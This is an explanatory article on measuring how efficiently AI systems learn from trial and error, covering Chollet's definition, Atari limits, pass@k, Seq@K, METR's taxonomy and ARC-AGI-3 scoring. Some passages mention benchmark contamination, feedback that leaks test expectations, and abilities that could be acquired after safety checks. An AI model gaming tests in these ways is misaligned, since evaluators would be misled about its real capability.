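# Sample efficiency of learning from trial and error as a measure of AI capability

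## What does it mean for an AI to learn efficiently from trial and error?

Sample efficiency is how much a learning system improves per unit of experience. The term comes from machine learning, where researchers have mostly used it to compare programs that learn to play video games or control robots. It also applies to large language models, the text-predicting systems behind current AI assistants, because they too can get better at a task by trying it, seeing what happens and trying again. An ordinary test measures how well a system performs when it is tested, while sample efficiency measures how much experience the system needed to reach that level, or would need to learn something new.

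Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) points out that a system able to learn unfamiliar work quickly while doing it would be useful even at jobs it did badly at first. It would also be harder to check for dangerous abilities before release, since it could acquire them afterwards.

Suppose two AI systems both score 80 out of 100 on a test of repairing a faulty office network, but one reaches 80 on its third try and the other on its three-hundredth. They are now equally good at repairing that network. For a network of an unfamiliar design, where every failed repair takes the office offline for an hour, the first system would probably be the better choice. This is uncertain because the number of tries doesn't show where each system started. The first may have scored 75 on its first try because it had met many such networks in training, while the second started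 at zero. Epoch AI saw something similar in its board game, where newer models outscored models from a year earlier because they started higher. It found no sign that they learned any faster.

### Samples, attempts and feedback

A sample is one unit of experience that a system learns from. It might be a move, a whole game or a training example, so a count of samples can't be interpreted without knowing the unit. An attempt is one complete try at a task, ending in success, failure or a score. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing AI agents on web pages, defines an attempt as beginning when the task resets and ending at success, at failure or when the agent runs out of permitted interactions. On one of its two task sets, a single attempt can run to 128 actions. An agent that succeeds there on its fifth attempt has used five samples if the unit is an attempt,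 but may have used several hundred if the unit is an action.

Feedback is whatever the system can observe after acting, and it varies greatly between tasks. *MDForge* (2026) deals with agents that design simulations of molecules, where one attempt uses hours of processor time and returns a single number at the end. An agent repairing software can run the tests, read the error messages and see which line failed. An agent that learns quickly from error messages may still learn slowly when it gets only one number.

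Sample efficiency is how much a system improves per sample, or how few samples it needs to reach a given level. A rising success rate over repeated attempts doesn't necessarily show improvement, because it rises even when a system learns nothing. Bai and colleagues gave an agent 100 questions that require combining facts from several articles, with up to five attempts at each. With no memory of its failures, the agent had answered 36 after the first attempt and 50 after the fifth. The 14 extra answers came purely from having more chances. When the agent wrote a reflection on each failure and read its reflections before trying again, it finished on 49.

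### Three places where a language model can learn

A language model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and on the text it is currently processing. It can learn through changes to either.

The weights take shape first in pretraining. Developers have the model predict the next fragment of an enormous body of text, and adjust the weights to make its predictions less wrong. A sample here is a piece of text. The model takes no actions and sees no consequences, so this is not trial and error in the usual sense, but it supplies most of what the model knows when trial and error begins. (It also takes far more text than any person could read, which is a puzzle in itself.)

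Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but through practice. The model attempts tasks, a procedure rewards the good attempts, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Here a sample is usually a complete attempt, although researchers working on video games count single steps.

A model can also learn in context, which means improving from what it has read, tried or noted during a task while its weights stay unchanged. The samples are the earlier attempts, observations and worked examples in its working history. What the model can learn from depends largely on the harness, the software around it that controls what it sees, what it remembers and which tools it can use. If the harness discards the record of a failed attempt, the model can't learn from that attempt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes learning from examples that someone else supplies from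 what it calls in-context reinforcement learning, where the model draws on a growing record of its own actions and rewards. Strictly speaking, only the second is trial and error.

Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, compared learning in context with learning in weights on 749 software-repair tasks, counting each complete attempt as one sample. Their model solved 5.3% of the tasks without any record of earlier attempts, and 76.4% with the record of its own earlier attempts at the same task in its context. That gain lasts only while the record stays in context, because the model's weights haven't changed. Conventional reinforcement learning made a lasting change, but the model then solved only 17.7% of the tasks. To move the gain from context into the weights, the researchers trained the model to make the same choices without the record as it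 makes with it. The model then solved 51.4% of the tasks, using 9.6 times fewer attempts than reinforcement learning.

These figures should be discounted somewhat. The model was tested on the same tasks it had practised on, and the search for a usable record continued until the record contained a successful attempt, so part of the 76.4% must come from the model following its own worked answer. The comparison also counts every attempt in the reinforcement learning training run, even if the best result came well before the end. Still, a gap this large is hard to explain by these factors alone, and Gou and colleagues found a larger one, 57-fold, on six text-adventure games.

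A claim that a model "learned from ten samples" could refer to ten passages of text, ten rewarded attempts or ten entries in its notes. The notes may produce by far the fastest improvement, but they disappear when the session ends unless the harness saves them. Changes to the weights persist and carry over to every copy of the model.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed making efficiency of this kind the definition of intelligence. Chollet's paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* describes intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency: roughly, how well a system turns what it already has and what it experiences into new skills. For a single task the idea comes down to a fraction:

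$$\text{intelligence shown} \;\sim\; \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

The full definition averages this over a stated range of tasks. Priors are everything useful the system has before it starts the task, whether built in or learned in earlier training. Experience is the useful information it picks up while practising. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the practice already revealed.

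Three people might get the same mark in a Portuguese exam. One already spoke Spanish, one took lessons for ten years, and one spoke only Finnish and needed six months. On this account, the Finn's result is the most impressive, because the Spanish speaker had large priors and the ten-year student had a lot of experience. If the exam consisted entirely of sentences from a phrasebook they had all memorised, generalisation difficulty would be close to zero and none of their results would be impressive.

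The phrasebook exam also illustrates why, on Chollet's view, a high score achieved through unlimited practice is weak evidence of intelligence. More practice increases the denominator. Past a certain point it also reduces the numerator, because a system that has rehearsed nearly every situation the test could contain no longer has to cope with anything new. The score then mostly reflects how thoroughly somebody prepared the system.

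Chollet's own tests have run into this problem. The ARC-AGI puzzles, first released with the 2019 paper, ask the solver to infer a rule from a handful of coloured grids. A developer can have a model invent millions of puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful solutions. The foundation that now runs the tests believes this has happened with leading models, deliberately or not (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3, while reasoning about a puzzle, used the correct code numbers for the colours although nobody had given it the code. This is good evidence that the puzzles were in the training data, but much weaker evidence of how much of the score they account for. The foundation's newer games count a player's moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) notes that an agent that presses buttons at random may eventually finish a level,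 but needs far more actions to do it.

One difficulty with the definition is that nobody can compute it. Chollet measures priors and experience by the length of the shortest program that would solve the task, and there is no general method for finding that program. Nor can anyone list everything a language model absorbed in pretraining. In practice, test designers instead try to hold priors and experience constant by using puzzles that require only elementary notions, such as objects and simple geometry, and by allowing few examples.

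The other difficulty is whether learning efficiency is what people mean by intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet in the form of a dialogue, doubts that the broad everyday notion reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but grants that this efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. That seems right. A surgeon who took thirty years to become excellent is still the right person to perform a difficult operation. But we can leave the definition of intelligence open and still want to know how fast a system learns, particularly if it will soon face something it has never practised.

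### History: Atari games and the two-hour limit

Researchers came to treat sample efficiency as a goal in itself through work on AI systems that play old video games. Most of these systems were small networks trained from scratch on one game at a time, and their results don't directly measure the sample efficiency of current language models.

In 2015 a program called DQN learned 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score, and matched or beat a professional games tester on 29 of them. The tester had practised each game for about two hours, while DQN had played each for 200 million frames, or about 924 hours. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) examined one game, Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by hopping across ice floes. After its full 924 hours, DQN scored less than a tenth of what the tester did. The learning curve of an improved version (its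 performance plotted against the number of samples used so far) was below 3.5% of the tester's score after two hours of play, at 19% after 116 hours and at 46% after 231. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched the tester within 20 minutes of practice.

One reviewer thought it unfair to compare how quickly people and DQN learn Frostbite. People start with years of experience of objects, animals and other games, while DQN starts with nothing, so they are hardly doing the same task. "Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" accepts this point but argues that machines should face the same task as people, which includes starting with prior knowledge. Language models have since changed this argument, because they start with a great deal of prior knowledge and their training data may well include a guide to the game.

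Researchers could often improve on results like DQN's by letting the program play for longer. Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) prevented this in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* by allowing only 100,000 steps per game, or about two hours of play, which is roughly what the human tester had been given. The limit also had a practical motive, since games are easy to replay but more experience can be hard to get in robotics or health care, as Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) note in *Bigger, Better, Faster*.

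Programs improved quickly under the two-hour limit. Schwarzer and colleagues credit EfficientZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), as the first program to learn as efficiently as a human tester. Their own program, BBF, exceeded the human level with a simpler method. But the limit covers only 26 games and leaves out those that demand long exploration. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports passing the human benchmark on all 57 games of the wider collection, with no limit on play, after 390 million frames, or about 75 days of continuous play. The previous record-holder, Agent57, had needed 78 billion frames, or roughly 41 years. Researchers still use the two-hour limit, for example in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026).

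### Few tries, much computing

The limit covered play but not computation, and researchers soon built programs that took advantage of this. Kaiser and colleagues' program learned to predict what the game would show next, then practised inside its own predictions for 15.2 million simulated steps. Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, showed that an older program did about as well from the same 100,000 real steps if it went over each one more often. The older program finished training within a day, while the simulating program took more than three weeks.

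Sample efficiency is therefore separate from computational efficiency, and a program can improve on the first while getting much worse on the second. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) replaced BBF's single network with five and averaged their outputs. With the same two hours of play, the five networks scored 0.96, compared with 0.84 for the single network, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the average human scores 1. Training them took about eight times as much computing.

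Language models also use more computing to save attempts whenever they think for longer before acting or reread a long record of earlier attempts. In Gou and colleagues' experiments, that record was typically more than 80,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the model had to process all of it before it could use what it had learned. Bai and colleagues therefore report tokens and calls to the model separately from attempts. Whether the extra computing is worthwhile depends on how much time and money an attempt takes. Making and measuring a new battery material in a laboratory takes much more of both than even a lot of extra computing. For a game that runs thousands of times faster than real time, playing again may take less.

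## How is learning from repeated attempts turned into a number?

Suppose two AI models each try to repair the same faulty program, and after each try they are told only whether the repair worked. Model A has a 0.10 chance of success on every try, no matter how often it has failed. Model B starts with a 0.05 chance but learns from each failure, which raises its chance by 0.05.

The chance of at least one success is one minus the chance that every try fails. For A that is $1-0.9^n$ after $n$ tries. B's chance of failing changes with each try, so its chance of at least one success in three tries is $1-(0.95\times0.90\times0.85)$, or about 27%.

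| Tries | Model A | Model B | Model B without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 19.0% | 14.5% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 56.4% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 96.7% | 40.1% |

B is behind A after one or two tries, level after three, and far ahead after ten, so which model someone would choose depends on how many tries they allow. The last column shows how B would do if its memory were wiped after every failure, so that its chance of success on each try never rose above 0.05. It would still have a 40% chance of succeeding within ten tries by luck alone, and the other 57 points come from learning.

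### Reading a number off the learning curve

The simplest measure is success at a fixed budget, which is the score after a chosen number of samples. Each row of the table is an example, in which a sample is one try.

A tester can also choose the score and count the samples needed to reach it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this time-to-threshold:

$$T_\tau=\min\{t_k : m_k \ge \tau\}$$

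Here $m_k$ is the score after $t_k$ samples and $\tau$ is the target. For a 10% chance of success, A needs one try and B needs two. For a 50% chance, A needs seven and B needs five, and for a 90% chance, A needs 22 and B needs nine. So the choice of target can reverse the ranking, just as the choice of budget can. A model that never reaches the target gets no finite number, which is a problem if this happens to half the models in a comparison.

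The area under the learning curve avoids choosing a single point. It adds up the scores along the whole curve, so a model that climbs early gets a larger area than one that reaches the same height late. *TIDE* (2026), a set of diagnostic measures for AI agents, uses the share of tasks solved within the first $t$ turns, where a turn is one action and the response to it:

$$\text{AUV}=\frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{P_0}{2}+P_1+P_2+\dots+P_{T-1}+\frac{P_T}{2}\right)$$

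$P_t$ is that share, and dividing by $T$, the maximum number of turns, keeps the result between 0 and 1. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both finished 80.7% of the household tasks in a text game called AlfWorld, but DeepSeek's area was 0.590 and Gemini's was 0.629, because Gemini tended to finish in fewer turns. The area measures speed well but learning poorly, because a model that already knew how to do every task would have the largest area.

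Slope comes closer. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn2Play Bench*, had models play 20 newly invented text games with hidden rules. In one of them, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Each model played each game five or ten times in a row. The researchers fitted a straight line to the scores,

$$y_t=\beta_0+\beta_1 t+\epsilon_t$$

where $y_t$ is the score in the $t$-th game and $\epsilon_t$ is whatever the line fails to explain. The slope $\beta_1$ is the number of points gained per game played. (*EdgeBench* (2026) uses clock time instead, and defines learning speed as the improvement over two hours.) Li and colleagues also calculated a learning gain, the average score in the last few games minus the average in the first few:

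$$\text{LG}=\frac{1}{k}\left(\sum_{\text{last }k} y_t-\sum_{\text{first }k} y_t\right)$$

with $k$ equal to two for the five-game series and three for the ten-game series.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 61.0 out of 100, but Qwen 3.8 Max had the largest learning gain, 25.2 points against 23.0 for Opus 5.5. Li and colleagues conclude that the best scorer isn't necessarily the best learner. That is surely possible, but a 2.2-point lead looks like weak evidence for it given the results of their own control, in which some models played with no memory of earlier games. Kimi K3 then had a learning gain of +0.3, close to the expected zero, but Claude Opus 5 had −5.1. It could neither learn nor forget anything between games, so the 5.1 points are almost certainly noise. The control used a simpler harness than the main comparison, so it is only a rough guide to the noise there. The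 gap between Qwen 3.8 Max and GPT-5 Mini, which gained 9.2 points, is much more convincing.

A stricter measure of learning gain compares performance with and without practice, as in the last two columns of the table above. *TIDE* does this within a single attempt. It takes the area a model achieves with its record of earlier turns and subtracts the area it achieves without that record. The difference was negative for several models playing FrozenLake, a puzzle about crossing a small grid, which means they did worse when they could see their earlier turns.

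### METR's taxonomy: score against spending

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, published a taxonomy of capability measures in July 2026. The taxonomy starts from two curves. The curve $s_A(x)$ gives the score an agent reaches after using an amount $x$ of money, time or tokens, and $s_H(x)$ gives the same for a human. The inverse, $s^{-1}$, gives the amount needed to reach a score, and a bar over a symbol marks a value that the tester has fixed in advance.

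| Measure | Formula | When it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed spending | $s_A(\bar x)$ | The score is still rising at $\bar x$ |
| Score at the plateau | $s_A(x)$ where the curve flattens | The curve never flattens |
| Spending at a fixed score | $s_A^{-1}(\bar s)$ | The agent never reaches $\bar s$ |
| Returns to spending | Slope of $s_A$, usually on a logarithmic scale | The slope follows no regular pattern |
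| Score adjusted for spending | Best value of $U(s_A(x),x)$ | People disagree about what a point is worth |
| Human-equivalent spending | $s_H^{-1}(s_A(\bar x))$ | No human reaches the agent's score |
| Expenditure horizon | Largest $x$ with $s_A(x)\ge s_H(x)$ | The agent wins at every budget |
| Saving relative to a human | Largest $s_H^{-1}(s_A(x))-x$ | No human reaches the agent's score |
| Relative cost at a fixed score | $s_H^{-1}(\bar s)/s_A^{-1}(\bar s)$ | The ratio changes with the target |

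METR's time horizon is a simplified version of human-equivalent spending. For each task, the tester records only whether the agent matched the score a human reached in a known time. The time horizon is the task length at which agents match the human score half the time.

According to METR, a single score is enough when the curve rises quickly and then stays flat, because any reasonable budget then gives about the same result. A single score is misleading when the curve keeps rising as the budget grows. For example, the scores of models A and B after two tries are accurate, but using them to predict the scores after ten would rank the models in the wrong order. METR thinks the curves for people and agents often cross in the same way, with agents ahead on small budgets and people ahead on large ones.

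A tester may still have good reasons to set a low token budget. METR cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which capped one test at 2.5 million tokens because the models otherwise succeeded too often to calculate a time horizon.

Measuring the spending needed to reach a fixed score works well if each new generation of models does the same things more cheaply. But a ratio of costs doesn't measure the ability to reach higher scores, and METR points to evidence that new models also reach scores that older models could hardly have reached at any price.

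In all of these curves, $x$ is spending rather than experience, so none of them measures learning directly. A score can rise with spending because the agent learns from its failures, thinks for longer before a single attempt, or has more chances to succeed by luck.

### Pass@k

The standard measure of success by luck alone is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used it to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 short programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100.

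Each of those 100 attempts started from the same instructions, with no access to the other 99. If the chance of success on one attempt is $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

which is the formula for Model A. A person rolling a die has a 17% chance of a six on the first roll and an 84% chance of at least one six in ten rolls, without getting any better at rolling dice. Pass@k rises with $k$ for the same reason.

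In practice nobody knows $p$. The obvious solution is to estimate it from some trial attempts and put the estimate into the formula, but Chen and colleagues showed that this gives a biased answer. They instead make $n$ attempts, count the $c$ that succeed, and calculate

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

which is the chance that a random selection of $k$ of those attempts includes at least one success. With one success in ten attempts, this gives a pass@5 of 50%, while the obvious method gives 41%.

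Pass@k only works if the attempts are independent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises the practice of using the number of test cases a single program passes as $c$ and the total number of test cases as $n$. A program that passes seven of its ten tests then gets a pass@5 of 100%, although it doesn't work.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested how far repetition alone can go. They gave models up to 10,000 independent attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software faults, they stopped at 250 attempts, by which point DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct had gone from solving 15.9% of the faults to solving 56%. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. A tiny model, Pythia-160M, went from 0.27% to 57% on a set of mathematics problems with 10,000 attempts. Over much of the range, the share of problems solved followed a smooth curve,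 approximately

$$c\approx\exp(ak^b)$$

with $c$ now the share solved, and $a$ and $b$ constants fitted to each model and task.

These gains are useful only if there is a way to pick out the correct attempt, such as software tests or a proof checker. For mathematics problems without a checker, Brown and colleagues tried methods that chose the most common answer or used a second model to score the answers. As the number of attempts rose from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems for which Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. The share for which the best of these methods selected a correct answer rose from 40.50% to 41.41%.

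A long, steady climb like this comes from averaging over problems of very unequal difficulty, not from learning, as Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* On any one problem, the chance of continued failure falls exponentially, as the formula for pass@k predicts. The slow curve appears only in the average. Take two problems, one with a success chance of 0.5 per attempt and the other with 0.001. The average success is 25% after one attempt, 50% after ten and 82% after a thousand. Nearly all the improvement after the tenth attempt comes from the hard problem, even though the model's chance of solving it stays at 0.001 per attempt.

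Averaging can also hide learning. A tester might measure the success rate on each successive try, counting only the problems still unsolved. The easy problems drop out first, so this rate can fall even while the model gets better at every remaining problem. To detect learning, a tester therefore has to compare results on the same problems with and without feedback.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) partly captures learning from repeated attempts by adding a second budget to pass@k. Its PASS@(k,T) is the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent runs, each with up to $T$ rounds of interaction. Raising $k$ gives the agent more chances to succeed by luck. Raising $T$ lets it look things up and react to what it finds, which it can't do at $T=0$ however many runs it gets. A higher score at larger $T$ doesn't necessarily show learning from failure, though,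 because the agent could use the extra rounds just to read a document it needed.

### Expected attempts and cost per success

If every attempt has the same chance $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the average number needed for the first success is $1/p$. Model A needs ten on average. Applying the same formula to Model B's first try gives 20, but B actually needs about 5.3, because

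$$E[\text{attempts}]=1+(1-p_1)+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)+\dots$$

and B's chance $p_i$ rises with every failure. The shortcut overstates the number of attempts almost fourfold for exactly the kind of model that learns.

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, turned the expected number of attempts into money:

$$v(m,p)=\frac{C_m(p)}{R_m(p)}$$

In their notation $p$ is the problem and $m$ the model. $C$ is the average cost of one attempt, and $R$ is the chance that the attempt succeeds. If the model can't solve the problem at all, the cost is infinite. Erol and colleagues therefore add a human expert to the list of options and take the cheapest one for each problem. Suppose an attempt costs 2 dollars and an expert charges 15. Model A costs 20 dollars per success, so the expert is the better choice. Model B costs about 10.60, but a buyer who had seen only its first attempts would estimate 40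 and hire the expert. (Real attempts also tend to get more expensive as the record of earlier failures grows, which would reduce B's advantage.)

Erol and colleagues used the measure to track prices. The cost of a correct solution to a problem from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, halved about every 2.6 months between May 2024 and February 2025. The fall came from new models, not from practice. Asking a model three or four times and taking the majority answer did not lower the cost on any of the six sets of problems they tried.

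Independent attempts can still be cost-effective when a checker is available. In the software repairs that Brown and colleagues studied, five attempts per fault by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the faults for $10.80, while one attempt per fault by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. Cost per success is also a natural measure for hacking, because an attacker may need to get in only once.

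### Seq@K: attempts with feedback

Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, propose a counterpart to pass@k in which the model can learn from its failures. Seq@K is the share of tasks a model solves within $K$ attempts when it receives feedback after each failure:

$$\text{Seq@}K=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}E\left[\max_{1\le t\le K}V_i(Y_{i,t})\right]$$

$Y_{i,t}$ is the model's attempt number $t$ at task $i$, and $V_i$ is 1 if that attempt passes and 0 if it fails. The formula for pass@k looks the same, but the model's input for each pass@k attempt is only the task, while for Seq@K it also includes all the model's earlier attempts and the feedback on them. A run ends at the first success.

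The October 2026 paper covers 16 models and 471 runs on seven sets of tasks. Two of the sets, MBPP Pro and HumanEval Pro, consist of programming problems. AdvancedIF tests whether a model follows complicated instructions, HealthBench uses medical questions, and ResearchRubrics uses research reports. The other two sets come from CL-bench, where the model has to apply specialist knowledge or an unfamiliar system of rules from the text it receives. In most comparisons, the model gets five attempts.

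Feedback took three forms. Binary feedback showed only that the attempt had failed. Raw feedback gave the details, such as the failed software tests or the requirements the answer didn't meet. In the remaining runs, the feedback was a critique written by a language model, which sometimes had access to the grading criteria.

The results for HumanEval Pro, averaged over three runs on 40 problems, show how much this matters:

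| Model | Five independent attempts | Five attempts, binary feedback | Five attempts, failed tests shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0% | 33.3% | 89.2% |

With independent attempts, the four models are within 11 points of each other and Gemini 3 Flash is last. When they can see the failed tests, the range is 52 points and Gemini is second. Sonnet 4.6 gains 26 points just from being told that it failed, presumably because it can work out the likely mistake by rereading its own code. Qwen3 Coder Flash gains nothing from the same information, and across the two programming sets, 48% of its revised attempts were exact copies of the attempt that had just failed.

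In one problem that Qwen3 Coder Flash failed, the tests called a function whose name appeared in the feedback but not in the instructions. The model's fourth response mentioned the mismatch but attributed it to a copying error in the problem and kept the wrong name. Sonnet 4.6 changed the name on its second attempt and passed. Yen and colleagues found this defect in 15 of 100 programming problems and excluded them from the comparison in the table.

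In the last column, the models saw the expected output of the failed tests, which was part of what the graders were checking. They were told not to write code for those particular cases, but some of the jump in that column must come from learning what the tests required rather than from learning to program better. The binary column is better evidence of learning from failure, and its gains are smaller.

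Rankings also changed on AdvancedIF, where Sonnet 4.6 went from last of seven models with independent attempts to joint first with feedback. The change in rank means less here because the scores with feedback were close. Four models solved all 30 tasks, and the lowest-scoring model solved 28 (93%).

Stronger evidence comes from a simulation by Yen and colleagues, in which a buyer tries four models on ten programming problems, chooses the best, and then uses it with feedback on other problems. On HumanEval Pro, the model chosen by pass@5 solved 70.8% of the new problems, while the model chosen by Seq@3 solved 96.8%. The trial also cost about a fifth less with Seq@3. The 95% interval for the 26-point advantage runs from 7 to 45 points, so its size is very uncertain, but it seems clear that Seq@3 led to the better choice. On MBPP Pro, the advantage was 8 points.

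Across 26 pairings of a model with a set of non-programming tasks, final scores with and without feedback were clearly related (a rank correlation of 0.68, where 1 means both scores put the pairings in the same order). But improvements after the first attempt with feedback were not clearly related to improvements without it (−0.08). Yen and colleagues interpret this as evidence that using feedback is a separate ability from producing a good answer by repetition. They may be right, but the correlation is weak evidence because its interval runs from −0.47 to +0.31 and many pairings are tied at zero. Independent attempts brought no improvement in 11 of the 26, often because the tasks were nearly impossible without feedback.

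On the specialist-knowledge tasks, critiques clearly improved on independent attempts only when the critic knew the grading criteria. The researchers counted a requirement as repaired if the model missed it at first but met it in its best later attempt. Models repaired 36.5% of missed requirements through independent attempts, 34.4% with binary feedback, and 36.8% with critiques from a model that didn't know the criteria. With critiques from a model that did know them, they repaired 73.8%.

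Revisions often failed even when the feedback was good. The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 classify 842 revisions, and it judged that 44% dealt with all of the feedback, 34% with some and 22% with none. Revisions that dealt with all of it could still fail by breaking something that had worked before. In one task, which set 18 requirements for a podcast review, GPT-5.2 missed four requirements on its first attempt and only one on its fifth, though it had met that one on the previous two attempts. Seq@K counts all five attempts as failures, so it doesn't reflect the drop from four missed requirements to one.

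Replacing the record of earlier attempts with a summary lowered success by 14.4 points on HealthBench and 6.1 points on the specialist-knowledge tasks, but made almost no difference in programming. A Seq@K score therefore measures a model in combination with the kind of feedback and the harness used in the test.

### The Survival Game

Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error*, define intelligence by the number of failures. They imagine a species whose members enter a room one at a time to answer a question. A wrong answer is fatal, and the species survives if anyone answers correctly. In their Survival Game, they count $X$, the number of failures before the first success, and check whether its mean and variance over many questions are finite.

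At the Limited level, the mean and variance of the number of failures before a success are both infinite, which Zhan and colleagues compare to trying every possible answer blindly. At the Capable level, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, so the system usually succeeds eventually, but the number of failures is very unpredictable. At the Autonomous level, both are finite. The researchers tell the levels apart by how quickly long runs of failure become rare. If the chance of exactly $x$ failures falls off like $x^{-\alpha}$, the mean is finite when $\alpha$ is above 2 and the variance is finite when $\alpha$ is above 3.

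The idea is appealing where errors can do great harm, because a low average can hide a few disastrous cases. But it has a serious flaw as a measure of learning. Model A never learns, yet it counts as Autonomous because its average of nine failures on its one problem and its variance of 90 are both finite. The same is true of any system with a fixed chance of success above zero. An infinite mean can arise when problems vary in difficulty and enough of them are nearly hopeless. The level then depends more on the hardest problems in the set than on what the system does after a failure. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the same unevenness in difficulty explains the slow growth of pass@k.

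The experiments don't involve repeated attempts either. Zhan and colleagues took the model's ranking of all possible answers and counted each answer ranked above the reference answer as a failure. For language models, the reference was the next word in a text written by a person. No model received feedback, and an equally good word ranked above the reference still counted as a failure. The method also treats failure counts as infinite when they are only large compared with the number of possible answers. This is hard to justify for handwritten digits, where a system can be wrong at most nine times, yet the method still rated a simple classifier as Limited.

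Under this method, nearly all the systems were at the Limited level on complicated tasks, and Zhan and colleagues projected that reaching the Autonomous level in general language tasks would take $10^{26}$ parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) and 70 years of hardware progress. That forecast extends a trend in how well models guess people's exact words, so it is weak evidence of how well they will solve problems. Sonnet 4.6 solved 97.5% of the HumanEval Pro problems within five attempts, far fewer than blind enumeration would need.

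### Choices behind every measure

The first step is to choose a unit for counting experience. Li and colleagues count games played, *TIDE* counts turns, METR counts spending, and ARC-AGI-3 counts moves. If the unit is the attempt, an agent can make a hundred small experiments within one attempt without adding to its count.

A tester also has to record each model's starting score. Otherwise the newer models in Epoch AI's board game would seem to have learned faster, when they only started higher. Subtracting the starting score fixes this, but a model that starts near the maximum score has few points left to gain. On AdvancedIF, GPT-5.2 went from 40% on its first attempt to 93% within five, while the smaller Qwen3.6 27B went from 67% to 100%. GPT-5.2 gained more points, but Qwen could not have gained more than 33, and it removed all of its failures while GPT-5.2 removed about nine tenths. METR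 suggests a scale that counts how many times the failure rate has fallen by a factor of ten, which would give more weight to improvements near the top. That scale is undefined for a model that never fails, so it doesn't help with Qwen, but harder tasks would.

Finally, a tester has to decide whether to tell the model its budget. In the Seq@K experiments, the instructions normally included a line such as "This is attempt 2 of 5". The scores for three attempts came from the first three attempts of those same runs, when the models had normally been told they had five. METR recommends telling both people and agents their budget and the scoring rule, since anyone would plan differently for a day's work than for a week's, but it doesn't know how large the effect is. A model that knows it has ten attempts can use the first two to find out how the task works, so if it is scored after two, it will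 look worse than a model that simply guessed.

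## How many moves does an AI need to work out an unfamiliar game?

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 small computer games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026 to measure how many moves a player needs to work out a new game and win it. This measure, called action efficiency, is a form of sample efficiency that counts only actions that change the environment, not internal reasoning. At release, every leading model scored below 1%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used about half as many moves per level as a typical person who completed the level.

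### What the player sees

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, and then the next grid appears, sometimes after a short animation. People and models get the same brief prompt to win, with no explanation of what winning involves.

In a game called ls20, the player carries a symbol around a map. Some markers rotate the symbol and others change its colour, and the player has to bring a matching symbol to the goal before running out of energy. In another game, g50t, rewinding creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path, and the player has to use ghosts to hold switches open. Players have to discover these rules by trial and error.

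Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far. The designers avoided words, numerals and conventions such as green meaning "go", so that general knowledge would help as little as possible.

Every key press or click that affects the game counts as an action. Thinking and running code don't count, so a model can reason for an hour about a single click without lowering its score. Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize keeps the other 110 private and uses 55 of them for its official scores.

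### Scoring a level

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. For each completed level it is

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

where $a$ is the number of actions the AI took and $h$ is the human baseline for that level. (The equation in *ARC-AGI-3*, the technical report, applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%. But the report's text gives a maximum of 115%, and *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring program, gives the formula above.)

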